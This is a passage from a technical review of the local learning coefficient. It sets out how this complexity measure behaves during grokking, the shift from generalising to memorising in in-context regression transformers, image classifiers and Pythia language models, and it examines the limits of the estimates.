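*Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026) studies a model simple enough for us to work out its learning coefficient by hand. Each input has one core feature $x_1$, which is the label (1 or −1) times a small number $\varepsilon$, and a list $z$ of $d$ nuisance features, which are random and unrelated to the label. The model outputs $uvx_1 + w \cdot z$.

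One experiment uses 400 training examples and 360 nuisance features. With so many features, the model can get nearly every training label right from chance correlations, which it learns quickly. The weight on the core feature grows slowly, over a time proportional to $1/\varepsilon$, and test accuracy stays low until that weight has grown. This produces grokking without weight decay. Too much weight decay can prevent the model from reaching the target accuracy.

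With $u$ and $v$ fixed, the training loss is quadratic in the 360 nuisance weights both before and after grokking, which gives a coefficient of 180. At the generalising solution the product $uv$ also has to keep its value, which raises the full LLC to 180.5. Grokking therefore doesn't loosen any constraint on the weights, although the full LLCs can't be compared because the memorising stage isn't at a minimum and so doesn't have one.

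The training loss falls because the core feature removes the error that the nuisance features leave, about a tenth of the squared error. This lowers the generalising solution's free energy by about 20 nats relative to the memorising one, while its coefficient, which is 0.5 higher, adds back only about 3. So a model can grok without a fall in the coefficient, at least if its memorising stage gets the labels right without fitting them exactly.

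*Grokking From Abstraction to Intelligence* (2026) claims to derive grokking from free energy, with a complexity of order $p^2$ for memorising and $p$ for generalising. It uses a proxy for the learning coefficient, and the objective in its model explicitly penalises non-sparse solutions. The model shows that a preference for sparse solutions would produce a sharp transition, but not that ordinary training has this preference.

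### Does the LLC add anything to the weight norm?

Rescaling the layers of a ReLU network can make the weight norm as large as we like without changing the exact LLC, but the norm can affect the estimated LLC. For example, the loss $0.01(ab-1)^2$ is zero both at $a = b = 1$ and at $a = 10$, $b = 0.1$, where the norm is larger. The exact LLC is 1/2 at both points, but the largest second derivative in any direction is 0.04 at the first and 2 at the second. With the sampler settings of Cullen and colleagues, the expected estimates are about 0.02 and 0.4. A network whose weights shrink could therefore have a falling estimate while its exact LLC stays the same.

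In the comments on van Wingerden's post, someone asked how well the weight norm would predict the test loss. Others plotted the norm for similar runs, and one concluded that it and the LLC measure basically the same thing in this setup, though not in more complex ones. Another commenter wasn't surprised, since training a toy model like this involves so few distinct events that many quantities would probably reflect them. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* describes another measure of network complexity that also rises during memorisation and falls during generalisation.

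A better test would use networks in which the norm and the LLC move in opposite directions. The digit classifier whose norm rose while it grokked would be a good candidate. Edmund Lau reportedly has networks that grok and end up with a very large weight norm but a small LLC. If that result is confirmed, the LLC measures something the norm doesn't.

### Does the fall come before test accuracy rises?

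A fall in the LLC would be useful as a warning sign only if it came before test accuracy rose. An early signal is possible, because Nanda and colleagues found that the rotation mechanism grows well before test accuracy improves. In the average curves of Cullen and colleagues, the LLC peaks before the network generalises, but much of the fall happens while test accuracy is rising. The Hessian trace also peaks early, so it would give about the same warning.

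Averaging over many runs can make the lead look longer than it is. Suppose that in every run the LLC rises slowly and then drops exactly when test accuracy jumps, and that these jumps are spread evenly between epochs 20,000 and 60,000. The average LLC then peaks near epoch 20,000, when the first runs start to generalise, but average test accuracy is only halfway up at epoch 40,000. The averages would show a lead of 20,000 epochs that doesn't exist in any single run. Cullen and colleagues have put the values for individual runs in their code repository, so it should be possible to measure the lead in each run.

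The other curves give less reason to expect the estimate to change before the test loss does. Van Wingerden's estimate moved together with the test loss. In Panickssery and Vaintrob's run, according to the commenter's description, the estimate was still rising after the test loss had begun to fall.

A fall in the LLC is a reliable warning sign only if it doesn't also happen in networks that aren't about to generalise. None of these studies reports an LLC curve for networks that never generalise, although Lakkapragada had 332 runs without grokking and Panickssery and Vaintrob trained networks on random tables. Those networks would be worth measuring, since a memorising network's LLC estimate may fall just because its answers become more confident.

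## Can a network generalise first and memorise later?

Yes, small transformers trained on a limited set of regression tasks often learn a general method first and then replace it with one that works only for those tasks. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) explains this as a tradeoff between loss and complexity, with complexity measured by the LLC. In these networks, the memorising solution has the higher estimated LLC once there are enough tasks, as the counting argument predicts. Training moves towards that higher value, the opposite of what happens in grokking.

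### Regression from examples in the prompt

The experiment comes from Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. A task is a hidden list of eight numbers, $t$. Each training sequence uses one task and up to 16 random inputs $x_k$, which are also lists of eight numbers. The output $y_k$ for each input is $t \cdot x_k$ plus noise. The transformer must predict each $y_k$ from $x_k$ and the earlier input-output pairs, so it has to infer the task from its prompt. Researchers call this in-context learning, because the network's weights don't change while it processes the prompt.

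Before training, the experimenters draw $M$ tasks from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, and every training sequence uses one of them. $M$ is called the task diversity. The sequences are always new, so the network can't memorise them, but it can memorise the $M$ tasks, which correspond to the training sums in modular addition. A generalising solution also works on new tasks from the same Gaussian, while a memorising solution does poorly on them.

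The generalising solution is ridge regression, which estimates the task as

$$\hat t_{\text{ridge}} = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} X^\top Y.$$

Here $X$ has the earlier inputs as its rows, $Y$ lists their outputs, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise and $I$ is the identity matrix. This is ordinary least squares with the coefficients shrunk slightly towards zero. No method has a lower expected squared error when the tasks come from the whole Gaussian.

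The memorising solution is a weighted average of the training tasks $t_1, \dots, t_M$:

$$\hat t_{\text{mem}} = \frac{\sum_m w_m t_m}{\sum_m w_m}, \qquad w_m = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j (y_j - t_m \cdot x_j)^2\Big).$$

This predictor weights each training task by how well it fits the earlier pairs. The papers call it dMMSE, for discrete minimum mean squared error, and it has the lowest possible expected loss on the training tasks.

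In a one-dimensional example, suppose the only training tasks are the slopes 1 and −1, the noise variance is 0.125, and the prompt has one pair, $x = 1$ and $y = 0.5$. Ridge regression estimates the slope as $0.5/1.125 \approx 0.44$. The memorising estimate averages the slopes 1 and −1 with weights proportional to $e^{-1}$ and $e^{-9}$, which gives 0.999. If the true slope is 0.5, more pairs in the prompt bring the ridge estimate closer to 0.5, while the memorising estimate stays near 1.

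### The number of tasks decides which solution appears

Raventós and colleagues found that an eight-layer transformer trained on up to about 64 tasks matched the memorising predictor. With many more tasks, it matched ridge regression, although memorising would have given a lower training loss. They put the threshold between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$ tasks. More training data moved the network closer to the memorising predictor below this threshold and closer to ridge regression above it. A smaller transformer had a threshold between $2^{11}$ and $2^{12}$ tasks.

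Near the threshold, some networks find the generalising solution first and the memorising one later. In *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism*, Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2023) tracked the loss on new tasks during training. With 128 to 2,048 training tasks, the loss fell until it matched that of ridge regression and then rose again, which they called forgetting.

Carroll and colleagues studied this with a two-layer transformer of 2.65 million parameters. They trained separate networks on different numbers of tasks, from 1 to 32,768, and one more on an unlimited supply of tasks. Every network started from the same weights and trained for 150,000 steps, with 1,024 new sequences at each step and no weight decay.

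| Training tasks | What happens | Step with the lowest loss on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | goes straight to memorising | 0–40 |
| 6–8 | partial dip towards ridge, then memorises | 1,360–1,860 |
| 16–128 | approaches ridge, then memorises | 2,570–14,700 |
| 182–256 | approaches ridge, then partly leaves it | 24,900–29,700 |
| 362 or more | approaches ridge and stays | 28,300–150,000 |

Carroll and colleagues also projected the outputs of all the networks onto a shared two-dimensional map. As the number of tasks grew towards the threshold, the networks' paths bent further towards ridge on the way to memorising. Random drift can also produce such bends, so they relied on the bends only because they coincided with the changes in loss.

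### A trade between loss and complexity

The free-energy formula can favour a simple solution when there is little data and a more accurate, more complex one later. Carroll and colleagues apply this to the two predictors. Memorising always gives the lower training loss, but its advantage shrinks as tasks are added, because a large set of tasks increasingly resembles the whole Gaussian distribution. The complexity of memorising should also grow, because there is more to store. By the counting argument, $M$ tasks contain $8M$ numbers, which would add $4M$ to the learning coefficient if each number had to keep its value. The complexity of ridge regression should not grow, because the method is the same however many tasks there are.

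With few tasks, memorising should then be simpler and more accurate than ridge, so the network should not approach ridge. With an intermediate number, memorising is more accurate but more complex, so the network should learn ridge first and memorise later. With very many tasks, the switch to memorising should come so late that training ends first.

The LLC is a property of a network's parameters, not of a formula, so Carroll and colleagues estimated it for the two predictors using networks that had either memorised or settled on ridge by the end of training. With few tasks, the memorising networks had a lower LLC than the ridge networks. As the number of tasks grew, the memorising networks' LLC rose, and it passed that of the ridge networks at about the point where networks began to approach ridge before memorising. Three smaller transformers gave similar results.

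This is good evidence for the explanation, because the LLC estimates and the loss on new tasks are separate measurements and the crossing occurs where the explanation predicts. The modular addition results implied a similar crossing, below which storing the table is simpler than learning the rule, but nobody had measured it there. Some of the sampling chains for networks with few tasks hadn't fully settled, which may make those estimates slightly too low.

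### Where the measurements fall short

The estimated LLC of the memorising networks stopped rising once there were more than 32 tasks, although by the simple count it should rise from 128 to 512 between 32 and 128 tasks. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the networks may only approximate the memorising predictor. The sampling method might also underestimate the increase. With their step size and chain length, a direction contributes less than half its true value to the estimate if the second derivative of the loss along it is below about 0.14.

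The plateau makes the timing hard to explain. Loss on new tasks is lowest at step 3,180 with 32 tasks and at step 14,700 with 128. If we treat training sequences as the samples in the free-energy formula and assume the LLC gap is the same in both cases, the loss advantage of memorising must be about a quarter as large with 128 tasks as with 32.

The memorising predictor's advantage over ridge regression probably shrinks only modestly as the number of tasks grows from 32 to 128. As a rough estimate, a single example can give up to about 3 bits of information about the task, and it takes 5 bits to pick out one of 32 tasks and 7 bits to pick out one of 128. The memorising predictor therefore needs roughly two examples with 32 tasks and three with 128, while ridge regression needs about eight in both cases. Either the true LLC keeps rising, or training steps don't correspond to samples in the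 way the formula requires. Carroll and colleagues use the formula only for qualitative predictions, since their networks learn by gradient descent.

The formula also predicts that every network will eventually stop approximating ridge regression, however many tasks there are, but the networks trained on 362 or more tasks didn't. Carroll and colleagues consider several possible reasons, including too little capacity, too little training and a loss of the ability to change late in training, but reach no firm conclusion. When Raventós and colleagues trained their smaller transformer four times longer, the threshold didn't change.

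It is also unclear whether a network that passes close to ridge is ever near a minimum of its own training loss, as the formula assumes. The LLC for ridge comes from networks trained on many tasks, and the loss surface around the same solution may have a different shape with 32 tasks. Raventós and colleagues found high loss barriers between networks trained on fewer than $2^{13}$ tasks and a network trained on unlimited tasks. So the finished networks lie in separate basins, but this doesn't show that a network crosses between basins when it starts to memorise.

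### The direction of change

Carroll and colleagues also estimated the LLC throughout training. For some of the smaller numbers of tasks in the transient range, it jumped around the training step where the loss on new tasks was lowest. A move from a simple ridge-like solution to a more complex memorising one would cause such a jump. With more tasks the jump was weaker or absent, although the LLC still ended higher than in the network trained on unlimited tasks.

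Towards the end of training, the estimated LLC fell in all the networks, including those that had memorised. Carroll and colleagues compare this with similar falls reported in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Those falls occurred in a network trained on unlimited tasks, as many of the weights in some of its components collapsed to zero.

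A rising LLC can therefore accompany the loss of a general solution, and a falling LLC isn't enough to conclude that one is forming. We'd need to know at least the training loss as well. In grokking, the training loss is already close to its minimum when the LLC falls. Here, the network moves from a simpler solution to one with a lower training loss.

### Complexity measured by compression

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, reproduced the change from generalising to memorising in three settings: linear regression, a classification task, and predicting the colours of balls drawn from an urn. Like Carroll and colleagues, they explain the change by a tradeoff between loss and complexity, but they measure complexity as the compressed size of the code and data needed to run each predictor. They object that Carroll and colleagues' account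 is only qualitative, because the LLC depends on the architecture and can't be computed for the predictors themselves.

Their model treats a network's output as a mixture of the two predictors and calculates how the proportions change during training. They fitted its three adjustable parameters to part of the data. For linear regression, it predicted the transformers' outputs with an average $R^2$ of 0.97. This supports the general idea of a trade-off, but it isn't specific evidence for the LLC as the measure of complexity.

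The model predicts that the time until a network is halfway to memorising grows faster than linearly with the number of tasks, $M$, and the urn experiments matched this prediction. Raventós and colleagues had found that the time of closest approach to ridge grows only as about $M^{0.47}$, but networks reach that point earlier in training. Wurgaft and colleagues also saw networks trained on many tasks drift slowly towards memorising. They therefore doubt that there is a fixed threshold above which longer training only makes a network more like ridge.

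### Is generalising just underfitting?

*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, 2026) offers an explanation that doesn't use the LLC. It writes the memorising predictor as a sum of polynomial terms in the numbers in the prompt. The first-degree term uses only the average training task. The third-degree term multiplies each earlier input by its output, adds up the results and applies the total to the new input. This works for any task, and with a long prompt it is close to ridge regression. Higher-degree terms depend on finer details of the training tasks and pull the estimate towards the nearest of those tasks.

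The models studied learn the low-degree terms first, so a network that behaves like ridge regression has learned only part of the memorising solution and learns the rest with further training.

They demonstrated this with random-feature networks, in which training changes only how fixed features are combined. These networks also approached ridge and later moved towards memorising. Because they are linear in their trained weights, the LLC is the same for all their solutions, so a network can generalise and then memorise without any difference in the LLC. The LLC could still play a role in transformers, whose features do change.

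Turnbull and Simon also trained 12-layer transformers on sets of 256 tasks and altered the sets' fourth-order statistics, which describe how the spread of the tasks differs from a Gaussian's. All the networks approached ridge first. Those trained on a typical set began to memorise soonest. Those trained with the fourth-order term cut to 0.3 of its size began later, and those trained with the term removed kept generalising to the end of training. The counting argument can't explain these differences, because the networks had the same number of tasks to store in all three cases.

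In a more extreme case, a random-feature network trained on only four tasks in three dimensions, arranged symmetrically around zero, solved new tasks almost perfectly. It had not memorised the four training tasks after a billion samples.

### Other tasks where generalisation fades

The same loss of generalisation occurs outside regression. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on data where they could get the right answer either from examples in the prompt or from associations stored in their weights. The networks first used the prompt and later relied on their weights, while the training loss kept falling. This happened across a range of model sizes and datasets.

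However, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) found in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* that the later strategy combines memorisation with some use of the prompt. In their experiments, in-context learning appeared quickly only because this hybrid strategy was slowly developing at the same time. They also found a setup in which in-context learning persists.

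*In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) derives the same order for a model of documents on a limited number of topics. Above a certain number of topics, the general solution comes first and lasts longer as the number of topics grows. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) finds that the test loss rises during training with 10 tasks but falls steadily with 100.

It isn't settled whether the number of tasks matters in itself. With a fixed amount of training, more tasks also mean less data for each. Carroll and colleagues' networks saw about 1.2 million sequences per task with 128 tasks and about 420,000 with 362. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) separated the two effects in a different setting by keeping each task's share of the data constant, and its networks still retrieved stored tasks at every number tested,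 up to 256. But in Raventós and colleagues' regression experiments, extra data per task made networks above the threshold behave more like ridge regression, so too little data per task can't fully explain the result there.

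## What has been measured in language models and other large networks?

A limited search found no study that compares the LLC of image networks trained on true and on random labels, or a language model's LLC on text it has memorised and on other text. The evidence from larger networks is therefore indirect. In image classifiers, the estimated LLC is lower in networks that do better on new images. In language models, it mostly rises during training, while the model gains abilities and probably also stores text. A single estimate for the whole model can't separate these two causes, and storing one passage hardly changes it.

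### What a random-label test could show

Like random tables for modular addition, random image labels can be fitted only by memorising, because, as *Memorization in image classification* (2026) explains, they have no meaningful relationship to the images. Networks that fit the same random labels perfectly still classify new images substantially differently. The study also finds positive interactions between memorised examples, even when the images are random pixels, so storing a thousand images may take less than a thousand times the capacity needed to store one.

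The exact LLC may be the same for random labels as for true ones, although one would expect random labels to give a higher value. With squared error, the coefficient is half the number of training outputs at any exact fit where those outputs can change independently. CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset, has 50,000 training images and ten classes, which gives 500,000 outputs and a coefficient of 250,000. A network with many millions of parameters might reach an exact fit with independent outputs as easily on random labels as on true ones, and both solutions would then have this coefficient.

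The estimates could still differ, because they also depend on how steep the loss is. Anyone running this test would need to repeat it at several sampler settings to tell whether a difference comes from the steepness or the exponent.

### Image classifiers with different test accuracy

Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18, an image network, on the true CIFAR-10 labels and varied one training setting at a time. Learning rates ranged from 0.005 to 0.2, batch sizes from 16 to 1,024, and momentum (how much of one step carries over into the next) from 0 to 0.9. They repeated each run with five random seeds. Training loss fell to zero in most runs, but test accuracy varied. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and higher momentum were each associated with higher test accuracy and a lower estimated LLC. A stronger penalty on large weights was also associated with a lower estimate.

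This comes fairly close to comparing memorising and generalising solutions, because the architecture and training images stay the same. However, all these networks presumably do much better than chance on new images, so none is strictly a memorising solution.

Differences in the networks' confidence could explain part of the pattern. Every learning-rate run had 30,000 steps, but the highest learning rate was 40 times the lowest, so the network trained at the highest rate had more opportunity to scale up its outputs. With the cross-entropy loss used here, larger outputs flatten the loss surface and lower the estimated learning coefficient.

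The batch-size runs are harder to explain in this way, because they all had the same learning rate and 100,000 steps. But the networks trained with larger batches saw each image more often, which matters for memorisation. The network with a batch size of 16 saw each image 32 times, and the one with a batch size of 1,024 saw each image 2,048 times. The estimates may be too low in the runs with a weight penalty, because those networks weren't at a minimum of the sampled loss.

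The sampling chains were also short. With $n = 50{,}000$ and $\beta = 1/\log n$, a direction contributes less than half its true value to the estimate if the second derivative of the loss along it is below about 0.26. Most directions are probably flatter than this once the training loss is near zero. If so, the estimate mainly reflects total curvature.

### The rise during language-model training

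Hoogland and colleagues tracked the estimated LLC during the training of small transformers and used its changes to identify stages of development. The estimate mostly rose as the models acquired abilities, whereas in grokking it tends to fall when the network learns the rule.

The free-energy formula may explain the rising LLC in the same way as for the regression transformers. Early in training, a language model has a high loss, and it can lower its free energy by becoming more complex if the loss falls enough. We would therefore expect the LLC to rise as the model learns general patterns of language, so the rise isn't evidence of memorisation.

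Lau and colleagues also estimated the LLC of their small language model, a two-layer transformer with 3.36 million parameters. The estimates were a tiny fraction of the parameter count and were very similar across ten training runs. The sampler used the loss on a validation set, which is text held back from training. Such an estimate can't reflect the memorisation of a training passage unless the passage also appears in the validation text, because forgetting it would not change the validation loss.

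Urdshals and colleagues estimated the LLC for Pythia, a family of open language models that all train on the same text in the same order. They used models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, at checkpoints from step 2,000 to step 90,000. The LLC rose smoothly with training except in models with 70 million parameters or fewer. One estimate for the largest model took about three and a half hours on a single high-end GPU.

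### Compressing language models

Urdshals and colleagues used these estimates to test their prediction that a model with a higher LLC tolerates less rounding. They rounded every weight to one of a limited number of values and found the smallest number that kept the increase in loss within 0.5 nats per token (a word or part of a word). For each model, this number rose almost linearly with the estimated LLC over a large range of checkpoints, with an $R^2$ of at least 0.98. The fits exclude some checkpoints that don't lie on the line.

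They tried other ways of degrading the models as well:

| Change to the model | Relation to the estimated LLC |
|---|---|
| Rounding the weights | more values needed as the LLC rises |
| Replacing weight matrices by products of smaller ones | mostly less compressible as the LLC rises, but flat late in training for the 6.9-billion-parameter model |
| Noise in proportion to each weight | mostly less noise tolerated as the LLC rises |
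| Noise of the same size for every weight | no simple relation |
| Removing attention heads | loss curves too uneven to compare |

The correlation is weaker evidence than the $R^2$ suggests, because each line consists of checkpoints of one model and both quantities rise with training. Urdshals and colleagues note that plotting the number of values against the training step gives similar curves. Anything else that rises steadily during training would also correlate with compressibility. A stricter test would compare models with the same amount of training but different LLCs.

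The absolute numbers don't fit the theory either. At a tolerance of $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the paper's formula for rounding, $(\lambda/d)\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$, gives at most half a bit per parameter, less than the one bit needed to distinguish two values. The formula is meant for small tolerances and leaves out a constant, so the experiment tests only the trend.

The tolerance of 0.5 nats is also too large for us to learn much about memorised text from this measurement. Suppose 1% of the tokens belong to passages the model can recite, and forgetting those passages would raise the loss on each of these tokens by 3 nats. The average loss would rise by only 0.03 nats, so a compressed model could forget every memorised passage and still be well within the tolerance.

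### Measuring one component at a time

Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, studied one Pythia model with a billion parameters in much more detail, measuring each of its 144 components (128 attention heads and 16 MLPs, the layers that process each position separately) at all 154 released checkpoints. The data were strings of nested brackets, in which the model has to predict the right closing bracket. They wanted to know whether the components that matter most for this task are also the most constrained by it.

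In tests with standard settings, the usual sampler, SGLD, moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions. When the pull toward the trained weights was strong enough to prevent this, the samples depended almost entirely on that pull and very little on the loss. A learning coefficient estimated with the standard settings may therefore describe parameters at which the model no longer does what it was trained to do.

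Ji and colleagues instead accepted only parameter settings at which the predictions stayed almost the same. Within that region the loss was very nearly quadratic, and the estimate for a component was close to

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_i \frac{s\mu_i}{1 + s\mu_i}.$$

The $\mu_i$ are the curvatures in different directions, and $s$ is the ratio $n\beta/\gamma$. A direction adds nearly 1/2 to the estimate if its curvature is much larger than $1/s$, and very little if it is much smaller. Between $s = 10^4$ and $s = 10^6$ the estimate grew roughly fifteenfold, because the curvatures had no gap between large and small values. If some directions had been clearly steep and the rest flat, the estimate would have levelled off at the LLC as $s$ increased. For this model, then, the estimate depends on how small a curvature one decides to count.

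On bracket strings, the total curvature of each component fell by a median factor of 9.4 before rising again late in training. Urdshals and colleagues found that the whole-model estimate on general text mostly rose. These results needn't conflict, because they concern different data and different parts of the model, but they show that the direction of change can depend on what is measured.

At the final checkpoint, ranking the components by estimated LLC gave roughly the same order as ranking them by the effect of removing each one, with a rank correlation of 0.64. The correlation was only 0.16 for brackets in natural text. Ji and colleagues did not study memorisation, but this weaker correlation suggests that looking for components with a high LLC may not be a reliable way to find stored text.

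### How much one stored passage matters

Suppose a language model is trained on a million sequences and memorises one that occurs only once. Suppose also that forgetting it would raise the loss on that sequence by 5 nats, so the model would assign it a probability about 150 times lower.

Apart from a term that keeps samples near the trained weights, the sampler draws parameters $w$ with probability density proportional to $e^{-n\beta L_n(w)}$. Losing the sequence adds 5 to the total loss $nL_n$, so with $\beta = 1/\log n = 1/13.8$ the exponent falls by $5/13.8 \approx 0.36$. If nothing else changes, parameters that have lost the sequence are still $e^{-0.36} \approx 70\%$ as probable as those that retain it.

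There are probably many more ways of forgetting a sequence than of remembering it, so most samples would forget it. Even if all of them did, the estimated LLC would rise by only 0.36. The effect grows with the number of copies in the training set:

| Copies | Cost of forgetting (nats) | Change in the exponent | Relative probability after forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.36 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 50 | 3.6 | 0.027 |
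| 100 | 500 | 36 | $2 \times 10^{-16}$ |

Sampling therefore strongly resists forgetting a passage that occurs a hundred times, but not one that occurs once. Urdshals and colleagues used an even weaker setting, $n\beta = 30$. With a million sequences, $\beta$ is 0.00003, and forgetting the single copy changes the exponent by about 0.00015 or less. They similarly say of a result in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) that the temperature acts as a resolution dial on the loss landscape. A coarse setting blurs details such as rarely seen passages.

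The sampler may not draw the passage at all. For their larger models, Urdshals and colleagues ran four chains of 100 steps with 32 sequences per step. That makes 12,800 sequences, or 1.3% of a million sequences.

By contrast, a direction in parameter space that only one passage constrains still adds as much as 1/2 to the exact LLC under the training loss, however rare the passage is. Under the population loss, the passage is so improbable that forgetting it barely increases that loss.

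Many stored passages together could still affect the estimate. With $\beta = 1/\log n$, forgetting 100,000 such passages would add up to 36,000. But this total doesn't show which passages the model has stored, and it also includes everything else the sampler disrupts, such as grammar and factual knowledge.

### Restricting the measurement

One remedy is to use a data-refined LLC, which is computed from the loss on only a small set of passages. With ten passages and $n\beta = 30$, forgetting one passage so that its loss rises by 5 nats raises the average loss by 0.5 and changes the exponent by 15. The sampler would then be very unlikely to move to weights that have forgotten the passage.

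Memorised passages are hard to compare fairly with other text. The model is probably close to a minimum of the loss on memorised passages, but on other text the loss usually still slopes downwards, as it does on the unseen sums in modular addition. A measured difference between the two could therefore reflect the slope rather than how the model stores text.

The loss function that Ji and colleagues use would avoid this problem. It measures how far the altered model's predictions move from those of the trained model, rather than how well they match the actual next token. The trained parameters are therefore an exact minimum of this loss on any text, memorised or not. The comparison passages should also be about as predictable as the memorised ones, because a model can give a passage a high probability without having stored it.

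The LLC can also be measured for a subset of the weights, as Ji and colleagues did. This would be most useful if a few components stored most of what the network memorised. Measuring components separately may mislead if they share a function. In the billion-parameter model, removing all eight first-layer attention heads together did far more damage than the individual removals combined.

Wang and Murfet also apply their reweighting calculation to single tokens and single components. The results, called per-token susceptibilities, depend on the covariance between the loss on a token and the excess loss due to a component. They used these values to choose which tokens to emphasise when training a language model with 3 million parameters. Changing the emphasis sped up or delayed the formation of the induction circuit, a mechanism that finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and copies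 what came next.

That circuit copies from the prompt, so it implements a general ability rather than storing training text. The same calculation could in principle show which components store a memorised passage, if some samples still reproduce it. If none do, the covariance has little to do with how the model stored the passage.

### Curvature and stored text

Other researchers measure memorisation through the curvature of the loss. A simple calculation suggests why this might work. Suppose the loss on one passage has a second derivative of 1,000 in some direction, and the loss on other passages doesn't depend on that direction. Averaged over a million passages, the second derivative is only 0.001. In another direction, where the second derivative is 1 for every passage, the average is also 1. So the direction that stores a single passage is sharply curved for that passage but nearly flat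 for the whole training set. With $n\beta = 30$ and $\gamma = 300$, that direction would add about 0.00005 to the estimated LLC.

*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) gives examples of a language model continuing repetitive web text before and after several kinds of edit to the model. One edit uses K-FAC, a common approximation to the curvature of the loss. Given leftover text from a "save for later" button, the original model continues with a standard sentence about reading the item on any device. The K-FAC version writes a different phrase about saving the item, while another edited version only repeats the word "measure". These few samples suggest that an edit can disturb recitation without destroying fluency, but they don't show how reliably. Curvature is also a different quantity from the LLC, because it depends on the choice of coordinates and the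 LLC does not.

In *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026), curvature means how sharply the loss bends when the image changes, rather than when the parameters change, so it isn't a measurement of the LLC either. (Diffusion models generate images by gradually removing noise.) As a model starts to memorise, the curvature on its training images separates from that on validation images. However, the curvature peaks only when memorisation is already high, and the curvature at a single image can't be used to tell how many times the model copies it.

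### How many bits a language model stores

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measure memorisation in bits by comparing the trained model with a reference model that represents general knowledge of the data. The memorised information in a text is the number of bits saved by encoding it with the trained model instead of the reference model. If a passage takes 100 bits with the reference model and 60 with the trained model, the trained model has memorised 40 bits. If the trained model's encoding is longer, it has memorised none. The method uses only the probabilities the two models assign to the text and doesn't measure the LLC.

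Morris and colleagues measured how much a model can store by training small transformers on random sequences, which contain no patterns to generalise. The amount stored levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. At this rate, the 5 nats (about 7.2 bits) from the earlier example take up the capacity of two parameters. This also shows why one passage barely affects a number that describes a billion parameters.

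The experiment also supports the counting argument's assumption that networks, at least when trained in the usual way, store examples by using many parameters rather than by setting a few very precisely. When Morris and colleagues trained models with 32-bit instead of 16-bit parameters, capacity rose only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, or about 9%. It should have risen much more if the networks stored data in the fine digits of their weights.

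Models like these would also suit a direct test of the LLC, because the number of bits they store is known. If the counting argument is right, the LLC should rise as the set of random sequences grows and level off when the model reaches capacity. Models could be compared at equal training loss only below that capacity, because above it they can't fit all their data.

### Generalising before memorising in small language models

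When Morris and colleagues trained models on increasing amounts of real text, the models memorised until their capacity was full. With still more text, memorisation decreased and the models began to generalise. In *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026) found the opposite order in small transformers trained on artificial grammars, with generalisation coming before memorisation. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because Morris and colleagues mainly compare datasets of different sizes, while Wang and colleagues follow training over time on one dataset.

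In one of their grammars, 60 tokens are divided into six categories of ten. A valid string has one token from each of five categories in a fixed order, with a token from the sixth category at the beginning or the end. There are two million valid strings, so a model that has learned the grammar perfectly and nothing else needs about 20.9 bits to encode each one. If a model needs fewer bits for its training strings, it must have memorised something about them.

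Wang and colleagues trained models of three sizes for a million steps. At first, all three improved equally on training strings and new ones, and approached the 20.9-bit level. The smallest model stayed near that level. The larger ones later needed fewer bits for the training strings and more for the new ones, and the largest changed most.

With a simpler grammar, they also examined the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens inside the network. They fed the models artificial vectors between the centres of two categories. Early in training, a vector close to one centre led to the predictions appropriate to that category. In the largest model, this pattern appeared within 300 steps, had weakened by step 76,000, and later disappeared. By then, even a vector at the centre of a category no longer gave the right predictions, although the model still handled real tokens fairly well.

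Neither measurement is the LLC, but the order of events resembles that in the regression transformers, where the memorising solution had the higher estimated LLC once there were enough tasks. Estimating the LLC of the grammar models throughout training, with the smallest model as a control, would show whether the estimate also rises when a language model starts to memorise.

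## Does a low coefficient show that a network will generalise?

A low coefficient does not by itself show that a network will generalise. The free-energy formula ranks solutions by their learning coefficients only when they have the same training loss, and the ranking is most useful for solutions of one architecture trained on one dataset. Even then, a lower coefficient only makes a solution more probable in Bayesian learning. Gradient descent may find a different solution, and the more probable one may still follow the wrong rule on inputs the training data don't cover.

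### Networks that ignore their input

A network that gives the same output for every input can have a very low coefficient. One example is a ReLU network for addition modulo 97 in which every hidden neuron receives a negative total input for every training pair. All the hidden neurons output zero, even after any small change to their weights. The loss then depends only on the 97 output biases, which are constants added to the scores. Adding the same number to all of them does not change the loss, so the LLC is 96/2 = 48 however wide the network is. This extends Levine's example of an unused neuron to the whole hidden layer.

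The network gets about one sum in 97 right, and its training loss is about $\log 97 \approx 4.57$ nats. Over 4,704 training sums, this loss adds about 21,500 nats to its free energy, as much as raising the coefficient by 2,500 would. The network therefore ranks far below a good fit with a coefficient of several hundred under the free-energy formula, although it would rank first on the coefficient alone.

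By the same conversion, with 4,704 examples, a difference of 0.01 nats in training loss counts for as much as a difference of 5.6 in the coefficient. Two networks with perfect training accuracy can easily differ by 0.01 nats in cross-entropy loss, because one assigns higher probabilities to the correct labels, so equal accuracy isn't enough for a fair comparison.

### Comparing different architectures

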